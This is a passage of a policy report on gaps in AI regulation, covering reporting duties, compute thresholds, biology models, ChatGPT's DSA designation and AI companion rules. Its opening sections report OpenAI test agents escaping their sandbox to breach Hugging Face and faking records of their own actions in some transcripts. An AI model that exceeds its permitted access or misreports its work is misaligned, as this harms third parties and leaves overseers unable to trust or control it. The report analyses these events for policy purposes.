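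Lawyers and reporters explain the result differently. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question, and OpenAI was testing hacking on set tasks in a closed environment. They think the increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial loss.

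Writing in July, before METR's findings, Arnold and Llerena noted that public reports did not say whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Greenblatt's summary, more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained faked records of the agents' actions, though the fakes were easy to spot and agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This makes the condition about deception easier to satisfy than it looked in July, but does not affect the condition about catastrophic risk. It also illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main complaint, that a company must already understand an incident quite well to know whether it has to report it.

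General laws on cyberattacks don't close this gap either. Under the GDPR, an organization that suffers a breach of personal data normally has 72 hours to tell its regulator. China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents likewise bind network operators, and California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. These duties fall mainly on the company that was attacked. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July but could not identify OpenAI's test as the source. OpenAI said it made that connection on 20 July, and it told the public the next day. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes hacking a crime only when it is intentional, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this attack.

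METR and Redwood were able to investigate because OpenAI gave them access. The agreement covered only the agents' behavior. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach and the quality of the company's own investigation, which are probably the first things a regulator would ask about.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have imposed duties before training began. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down, with annual outside audits to follow. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that he believed the bill would have covered the July attack. He is probably right that some duties would have applied, since they did not depend on release. But the bill required incident reports only when an incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so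 OpenAI could have made much the same argument about notice as it can under SB 53.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal bases, neither specific to AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance is an old doctrine about interference with rights that a whole community shares.

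The complaint challenges OpenAI's conduct before any release. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections during experiments, tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and assured the public that such testing was under strict control. The last allegation is important for the fraud claim, which requires misleading statements. A company that had said nothing about its internal testing would be harder to sue for fraud.

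The complaint cites a claim by OpenAI that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face on 20 July.

Much of the complaint concerns disclosure. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public, Xinhua reports. The Attorney General accuses the company of answering subpoenas with published material and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

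The suit shows that general law can apply to internal testing, at least enough to support a subpoena and a complaint, but it is a slow and uncertain substitute for a specific duty. The state sent its subpoena on 30 September, eleven weeks after the attack, and a court still has to decide whether testing software can be a public nuisance. The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant, a fifth of the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Courts can also count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a company misled, which could produce a far larger sum. The state is also seeking the profits from the alleged violations and orders that would change how OpenAI works, which could matter more than the penalties.

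### Is the exemption still justified?

The argument for exempting research has two parts. The first is freedom of research, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects and the AI Act's recitals give as a reason for the exclusions. Regulators are badly placed to judge an experiment in advance, and paperwork designed for products would fall on students and small laboratories. The second is that an unreleased system has no users for a product safety law to protect.

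OpenAI says it turned the safeguards off to measure what its models could do and to design better protections. A law that punished companies for what they discovered in such tests might also harm safety by leading them to test less. Arnold and Llerena take this concern seriously and suggest that companies could report some incidents anonymously and in aggregate.

The July attack mainly weakens the claim about users. OpenAI's prototype had no users, but the attack harmed another company's customers and staff, who had no part in the test. An exemption that assumes research stays in the laboratory works well when the system being studied can't leave it. Most AI research still meets that condition, including nearly everything universities do with small models, so the attack doesn't justify abolishing Article 2(8) or its Chinese equivalent outright.

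The argument from research freedom is stronger, but it doesn't rule out every duty. The EU has long regulated laboratory work with genetically modified microorganisms. Directive 2009/41/EC requires laboratories to assess the risk, use containment that matches it, notify the authorities and report accidents, whether or not they sell a product, and scientists may still study what they like. The comparison is limited because biologists have settled risk classes for microbes, while nobody has an equally settled scale for AI models. But a duty to tell the victim and an authority after an escape doesn't need such a scale, and it interferes much less with research than prior approval does.

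The frequency of such escapes is harder to determine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which agents got into outside systems, and METR has documented dozens of other cases of agent misbehavior across the major companies, according to The Decoder. Where disclosure is voluntary, a company with no reported incidents may have contained its models well or may have chosen not to report.

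OpenAI no longer defends the full exemption. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

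Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July, citing the attack as a reason for it. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on a federal order. But its reporting duty would cover only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account on the education site DeepLearning.AI. The draft bill dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

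## Thresholds and lists that leave systems out

Many of the strictest duties in AI laws apply only to systems above a certain size or to listed uses, even if a system is released to the public. Legislators can't measure danger directly, so they rely on training computation, the number of users, the developer's revenue or the system's purpose, which tend to go with it. Some dangerous systems fall below all the thresholds and have no listed purpose.

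### What each line stands in for

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. The provider must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. SB 53's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe compute as an imperfect proxy for capability, but explain that it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which a company can estimate before training starts.

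A compute threshold misses capable models trained with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, would take about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP three years later (4.5 halvings). Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to its training compute.

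A second weakness of the EU rule is that the Commission does not treat the standard for high-impact capabilities as fixed. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a provider whose model is above 10^25 can argue that newer models have overtaken it. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end, although the model is as dangerous as it was on the day of its release. The provider has to prove its case and can't use its own safeguards to do so.

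The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its threshold at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. User numbers are a proxy for how many people a failure could affect. Smaller services still have the DSA's general duties, but they are exempt from the yearly assessment of systemic risks, the independent audits and the duty to share data with outside researchers. The number of users is a poor measure of how badly a service can hurt each one, and companion apps, for example, are typically well below the threshold.

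SB 53 also has a revenue threshold, mainly as a proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance. A developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations but has annual revenue of $500 million or less must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of its internal risk assessments. These lighter requirements apply even to a startup that has spent billions of its investors' dollars on training before selling anything.

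Annex III of the AI Act names particular uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system intended for one of these uses is normally high-risk, though the duties that follow are postponed. The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a system that prices car insurance is outside the list, even if it makes the same kind of mistake about the same customer. A provider may also conclude that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people.

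### A fine-tuned model, with numbers

Most companies don't train a large model themselves. They fine-tune an existing one by training it further on their own data. The AI Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

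Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it in the EU. A second firm fine-tunes it with a tenth as much compute, 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The one-third threshold for this model is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the firm is well below it. If the firm could not know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines would set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and the firm would still be below it.

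The original developer therefore remains the only provider of a model with systemic risk, and must handle testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. The second firm has none of these duties, but if it builds the model into a hiring tool, for example, it takes on the separate duties of a system provider, which concern that tool and its intended use. SB 53 covers neither company, because even the combined total of 1.32 × 10^25 is far below the 10^26 threshold.

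If the second firm had used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have become the provider of a new model, which the Commission would have presumed to pose systemic risk because the original did. The firm would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the safety duties for the modified model. Its documentation would have had to cover only the changes.

The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect the model's risks. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is doubtful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could undo much of a commercial model's safety training. That takes a negligible amount of compute, far below the one-third threshold. Although compute is a reasonable measure of how much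 a model has learned, it is a poor way to tell whether somebody has removed its safeguards.

The test also treats similar amounts of compute very differently. The fine-tuning in this example used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, twelve times the 10^23 at which the Commission starts to regard a language model as general-purpose. A company that used the same amount to train its own model from scratch would need documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, but the fine-tuner needs none of these for its modification.

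*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the broader question of whether a change is significant remains open in principle in each case, so the AI Office could argue that a small modification made a firm a provider. But the European Commission tells companies in its *General FAQ* that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically" when they pass the one-third threshold, and a firm that relied on this would have a good reply.

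### Biology models and DNA orders

Models that specialize in biology can fall below several regulatory thresholds at once. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, and its collaborators released Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of many species that can generate new sequences. Anyone can download it. Training took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fiftieth of California's. Such models help researchers interpret mutations and design treatments, but the same knowledge could in principle help someone cause harm. For this reason, Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, though no compute threshold required them to.

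Evo 2 is well above the 10^23 FLOP at which the EU's rules on general-purpose models usually begin. However, the Commission's test also depends on whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission includes text because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across many subjects, and this reason does not clearly extend to DNA, although DNA is also written in letters. A model that does only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose even if it formally passes the test. In the closest of the Commission's examples, a model of weather or physical systems trained with 10^24 FLOP is out of scope.

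The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But this power covers only general-purpose models, so the Commission can't use it on a specialist biology model, however dangerous the panel thinks the model is. Annex III doesn't list biological design either, and a tool built solely for scientific research is exempt from the Act. A general chatbot that is much worse at biology could therefore have more duties concerning biological risk than the specialist model.

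California's SB 53 would probably also leave out a specialist biology model, even one trained with 10^26 operations, because the law covers only "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and design for general output.

The United States briefly had a lower reporting threshold for biological models. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set it at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, compared with 10^26 for models in general. Evo 2 would have been far above the lower threshold, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a month before the model came out.

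China has no compute threshold for AI models that design DNA. Its generative AI measures do not cover research tools that are never offered to the public, and none of the triggers for outside expert review under its 2026 ethics measures describes a model that designs DNA. China's 2023 science ethics rules require expert review for some research that creates new species, but they are aimed at the laboratory work rather than the software.

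A design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes the physical DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. Many of these companies check each order against databases of dangerous organisms and verify that the customer has a legitimate use for it. This screening works the same way whether a person, a chatbot or Evo 2 wrote the sequence, and it still works when a model's weights are already public. It may therefore be a better safeguard than any threshold on models, but separate instruments cover it, and these are also incomplete.

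Under the US framework, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued in 2024, laboratories with federal grants were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Privately funded buyers had no such duty, and suppliers did not have to screen if they were willing to lose federally funded customers. In May 2025 an executive order directed the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed in August without a new text.

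In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen orders for sequences of concern and check who is buying. The Act would not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, requires buyers of listed equipment and biological agents to register their purchases so that officials can trace them. The law itself does not require DNA manufacturers to screen orders.

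The rules on models and the rules on DNA together still leave gaps, because AI regulators have no authority over DNA orders, and rules that apply only to grant holders don't bind everyone who can place one. A binding duty on every DNA supplier to screen orders would cover much of the risk without any change to AI law. It would need regular updates, because screening software has to keep pace with the design models. A lower compute threshold for biology would be a useful supplement, although it would mostly affect universities and nonprofits, which are least able to handle the paperwork.

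### How ChatGPT became a search engine

Officials can also change what a threshold covers without changing the number, by reinterpreting what the number applies to. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA. The law, which dates from 2022, has top-tier categories for online platforms and search engines but none for chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine because it is a "hybrid service" that responds to users' prompts in several ways, including by searching the web.

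The legal argument depends on the DSA's definition of a search engine, which covers services that let users search, in principle, all websites and that return results in any format. An article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2026) reports that several scholars read "any format" as including a written answer, though others consider ChatGPT a mixture of search engine and platform. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not contest the search engine label. It adds that users no longer have to select a search mode, because ChatGPT automatically searches the live web when it determines that a question requires it.

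ChatGPT's user count passed the threshold quickly, but the Commission took longer to act. ChatGPT's search function had 11.2 million monthly EU users in the period to October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. By October 2025 the reported figure was 120 million, and a Commission spokesperson said that an assessment had begun (Euronews, 2025). The Commission hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*, but the decision came five months after that, when the figure was 159.1 million. The new duties apply only from January 2027, so ChatGPT will have spent some fifteen months far above the threshold without them.

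It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The 159.1 million figure counts users of the search function, and many conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. If the Commission took the same approach here, a user who talked to ChatGPT about suicide might be protected only when the model ran a search. The Commission has not drawn that distinction in its announcement, and the DSA requires designated services to assess effects on users' mental well-being.

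Some of the duties also fit chatbots poorly. The largest services must offer at least one way to recommend content without profiling the user. ChatGPT users can turn off its memory of past sessions. But Olaizola Rosenblat points out that a single conversation may still reveal the user's job, health and politics, and the answers draw on all of it.

ChatGPT is the first chatbot in the DSA's top tier, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The only other search engines in that tier are Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, so standalone chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini app remain outside it. Some AI features are covered as part of a larger service. The Commission is investigating Grok, for instance, as part of the social network X, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*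 (PPC Land, 2026). A chatbot that never searches the web is harder to cover, whatever its size, because it is not a search engine and is not a platform unless its users publish content through it.

Campaign material on the EU's child safety portal, Better Internet for Kids (2026), proposes the simpler solution of adding "online chatbots" as a third category when the EU reviews the DSA in 2027. This would remove the need to ask whether a chatbot searches the web, but would not help with chatbots that have fewer than 45 million users.

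### Why lawmakers use thresholds, and how they revise them

Thresholds are easy to apply. A company can work out from its own records whether a law applies to it, often before it has built anything, and the regulator needs to check only a number. Testing what each model can do before deciding whether the law covers it would instead require many tests and lead to disputes over unwelcome results. Thresholds also protect companies that pose little risk. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses only modify existing models, and that those making small changes should not face all the duties of a provider.

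These are good reasons for using a threshold as a first filter, but they don't justify making it the only test, particularly for a harm that one small model could cause. The EU's compute rule is better designed than California's here, because the Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the threshold and excuse one above it. SB 53 provides neither power.

Lawmakers have given officials different amounts of freedom to revise each line:

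| Line | Who can change it | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or the member states can object |
| AI Act, Annex III | Commission, by delegated act | Can add uses under the eight existing headings, but not a new heading |
| Commission's one-third guideline | Commission, by revising its guidelines | Not binding; the EU's Court of Justice has the last word |
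| DSA, 45 million users | Commission, by delegated act | Only to follow changes in the EU's population |
| SB 53, 10^26 operations and $500 million | California legislature | A state department must recommend updates every year from 2027 |

A delegated act is a measure that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law. It is much quicker than new legislation, so the limits in the table matter. The Commission could probably add car insurance to Annex III by delegated act if it showed that the risk was as great as for the uses already there, because essential services are already one of the eight headings. It could not add the design of biological sequences, because none of the headings covers it.

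Guidelines are even easier to change. The Commission's draft had a different threshold from the 10^23 FLOP set in the final text, and its examples included several models trained with less compute than that. The Commission decided that these were noncommercial research models and not typical of what the Act should cover. The change spared academic groups some paperwork, but the threshold now depends more on who usually builds small models than on what those models can do.

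## Emotional dependence on AI companions, a harm most rules do not name

An AI system can be well above every threshold in a law and still cause harm that the law does not describe. The clearest current example is AI companions, chatbots designed for a continuing emotional relationship with the user. Some users come to depend on them over months of conversations in which nothing illegal happens.

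### How dependence builds up

Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a woman surnamed Chen who used Doubao, the AI assistant of the Chinese company ByteDance, to build a chatbot modelled on her ex-boyfriend in November 2025. She uploaded recordings of his voice and described his personality and background. By the time ByteDance closed the feature the following July, she and the chatbot had exchanged over 35,000 messages, roughly 140 a day. She had wanted to say things she had bottled up, but she became addicted to the chats and began to value the always-available chatbot more than her memories of the man.

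Most rules on chatbots would have done little for her. Content rules apply to messages one at a time, and probably few of hers would have broken one. A disclosure rule would have required a notice that she was talking to software, which she knew because she had set it up. Data protection law might have given her ex-boyfriend grounds to complain about the recordings, but it does little to address her attachment.

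Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an interview with the Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan, explains how such attachments form. Users confide in a chatbot, and it uses what it learns to affirm them, which encourages them to confide more. Some chatbots also make users feel guilty when they try to leave. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. Each message is harmless, but after months of them the child may rely on the companion instead of on other people.

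Surveys show that many children use chatbots for company, but not how many are harmed by it. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that over 20 percent of more than 8,500 Chinese minors surveyed in 2025 said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. Galissaire's *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (2026) reports that in a French survey of 970 children and teenagers, 14 percent of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it.

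OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomized trial of chatbot use with 981 adults, which Fang, Liu and colleagues published in 2025. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use.

### Where the EU's current rules stop

The EU has no law specific to AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) of the European Parliament's research service noted in May, but several general laws may apply.

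Article 5 of the AI Act, on prohibited practices, comes closest to covering emotional dependence. Its first ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, argues that this wording suits harms that follow from one traceable decision, whereas dependence builds up gradually without one. Recital 29 may reduce this difficulty slightly, because it mentions harms that accumulate over time. An authority would still have to identify a decision that the manipulation caused, and opening the app again in the evening is unlikely to qualify.

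The second ban in Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires a material distortion of behavior and likely significant harm, but the person need not have been led to a particular decision. An AI companion that pretended to be hurt whenever a twelve-year-old logged off might well violate it. But an adult who is lonely after a divorce does not clearly have any of the listed vulnerabilities.

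Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Roeingh thinks most companion users already know this, and that a notice at most reminds someone who has become absorbed in the conversation.

Data protection law has led to penalties. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka Inc., the American maker of the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and to emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. Roeingh attributes the fine to an inadequate privacy notice and a lack of effective age checks, which had let minors open accounts. The authority was plainly worried about more than privacy notices, but it could enforce only data protection law, and Luka could have fixed both problems without changing what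 Replika said to lonely adults.

The DSA is mainly about services that carry content from some users to others. Article 28 requires online platforms open to minors to protect their privacy, safety and security, but exempts micro and small companies (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). A companion app where users publish characters for others to try may be a platform in that respect. An app that offers only private conversations with a chatbot is probably not a platform, because no other users see the content. Article 25 prohibits platform interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but Roeingh doubts that it covers what a chatbot says. Most companion apps are also too small for the DSA's strictest duties.

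### The proposed KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act (Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy). Article 14 would require providers of companions and general chatbots open to minors to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Providers would also have to test for risks before release and monitor them afterwards. Children under 13 could use these services only through parental controls. Social networks, video platforms and games could not switch a companion on automatically for minors or promote it to them.

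The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* treats chatbots more leniently than social media. It would prevent children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on social networks and video-sharing platforms, but it sets no equivalent limit for chatbots. The European Parliament wanted a minimum age of 16 for AI companions too, or 13 with parental consent (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

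Roeingh points out several problems with Article 14. It would require providers to predict when attachment will become dependency, although the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A chatbot can also seem like a friend just because its training made it agreeable and empathetic, and the article does not expressly address training. Micro and small companies would not have to monitor their systems after release. This exemption seems badly suited to companion apps, because dependence appears only after months of use and a small company can easily run one on somebody else's model.

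The rule on memory is the most concrete part. By default, a chatbot could not use what it learned from a minor in earlier conversations, except where necessary for safety. A companion without a memory is much less like a friend, but it might also miss that a child talked about suicide the night before, which is why the exception exists. To use the exception, a provider would presumably have to store and check earlier conversations, so the rule might limit the companion's replies more than the information the company keeps.

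The KIDS Act is still a proposal, and the Commission has been collecting feedback on it. Even if the Parliament and the member states adopt it unchanged, Article 14 will not protect adults such as Chen.

### China's companion measures

China's companion measures also protect adults, unlike the proposed EU rules. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a Japanese translation of the measures' full text by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa.

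Article 8 bars providers from pandering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. It is unclear whether an authority must prove all three. If so, it would need evidence about a user's friends and family, which the provider seldom has. Article 10 may be easier to apply because it concerns the design of the service. It prohibits providers from aiming to replace social contact, control users psychologically or cause addiction.

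Other provisions regulate the conversation as it happens:

- Providers must remind users of the time whenever they have used a service continuously for more than two hours. Latham & Watkins describe this as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but in the translated text it applies to everyone. Dependent users must also get a prominent reminder that they are talking to AI.
- A provider that finds a user in extreme distress must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If life is in danger, it must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
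- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep talking to delay the exit.

The two-hour reminder has a weakness. Someone who talks to a companion for five hours in one sitting should get two reminders, but someone who spreads those five hours over many short sessions gets none.

In China, minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives, even with their parents' permission, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other companion service. AI Safety China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) found that regulators strengthened the protection of children between the December 2025 draft and the final text but relaxed other provisions. One of the relaxed provisions had required a human to take over the conversation in cases such as suicidal thoughts, which would have been difficult with millions of users.

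A provider must assess the safety of its service and report to the provincial cyberspace authority when it launches a companion service or adds companion features, so even small services are covered from the start. It must also do so when new technology changes the service significantly, when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when the service may endanger national security or the public interest. The threshold of 100,000 monthly active users is 1/450 of the DSA's.

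The maximum fine of 200,000 yuan applies only if a violation harms someone's life or health. Other violations can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, but only if the provider refuses to correct them or the case is serious. An order to suspend new registrations or close the service would cost a company like ByteDance far more.

### Platforms close their companion features

The largest platforms removed AI companions from their assistants without waiting for an order. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao on 30 June. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao closed theirs on 15 July, the day the measures took effect. Doubao had 382 million monthly active users in June, though only some of them had companions. It gave users until 15 October to save their characters or move them to Maoxiang, a separate ByteDance companion app, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for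 Minors*.

Roeingh is too generous to the regulators in counting the shutdown as enforcement, since the companies announced it before the measures were in force, and the measures do not ban companions for adults. Given the timing, the rules were probably the main reason, but an industry observer quoted by Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, suggests that the companies also wanted to spend less on features that made little money. Doubao's notice called the change a "product adjustment".

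The withdrawal also affected uses other than companionship. People had used the same custom characters to practice languages and write scenes, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). Removing every character may have been easier than working out which ones offered emotional interaction.

Some users moved to other chatbot services, several of which reported an influx and began requiring identity checks. Not all of these checks are thorough yet. Roeingh notes that Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that the app "may" verify age, and that minors can get around China's national ID system with someone else's ID.

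### New seams around the Chinese measures

Companion services now have their own rules, so how they are defined matters more. The exclusions for work assistants, teaching tools and similar services apply only where there is no sustained emotional interaction. A tutoring app that explains algebra is therefore exempt, but it arguably falls under the rules once a pupil starts confiding in it every night. The provider has to notice that change but has little reason to look for it.

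董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the definitions are imprecise and that the measures should distinguish companies that serve users directly from their suppliers. They also find the definition of vulnerable groups too narrow and propose adding mental state, which would cover a depressed 30-year-old, for example.

The measures probably do not cover internal use, so an employer could give its staff a chatbot for emotional support without having to provide reminders or a crisis response under these rules. Yet employees may find it harder to refuse an employer's chatbot than to delete an app.

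Lawyers disagree about whether the measures cover offshore providers. Latham & Watkins thinks they probably do not. 贾 and 龙 (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, argued that the draft could cover a service offered into China from abroad, since it defined providers by whom they served and did not specify where they had to be based. The final text still refers to services for the public in China, so their reading remains possible. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* concluded that the draft did not cover Chinese products aimed at users overseas.

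### The United States: crises and false claims

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service and workplace tools, much as China's rules do. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. When they know a user is a minor, they must also take steps against sexually explicit content and, by default, remind the user every three hours to take a break.

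SB 243 does not require operators to prevent dependence. The original bill would have required them to take reasonable steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares Chinese rules with those of California and New York. It argues that the American laws generally let users decide the form and extent of their relationships with AI and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, whereas the Chinese rules assume that users are vulnerable and try to protect their social ties.

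People who suffer an injury because an operator broke SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Negligence and product liability law may cover more cases. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, a companion service, alleging that chatbots fostered dangerous dependence and in some cases led to suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of one mother's claims against Character.AI proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not establish whether a company must pay damages for dependence alone.

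The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companions for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Such orders gather information and impose no safety duties. A case about dependence itself would be hard to bring, because an unfair practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm ordinarily does not qualify as such an injury. Deception is easier to prove, for example if a company falsely advertised its companion as a qualified therapist.

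The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is outside its authority. Under its guidance on general wellness products, revised in January 2026, the FDA also does not enforce device rules against low-risk products for purposes such as relaxation or managing stress. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is therefore a device, while the same chatbot sold as a friend to talk to at night generally isn't, even though lonely or depressed people will use both.

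When the FDA's advisers discussed mental health chatbots in November 2025, the agency had not authorized any that used generative AI. Woebot, an older therapy chatbot with scripted answers, had shut down that June, and its founder largely blamed the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements. A company can avoid that cost by making no medical claims, so the rules give an advantage to products that promise less, whether or not they are safer.

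### The same dependent adult in three places

Suppose an adult has become dependent on a companion app after six months of daily use but has had no suicidal crisis. The table applies the six coverage questions to the closest instrument in each jurisdiction.

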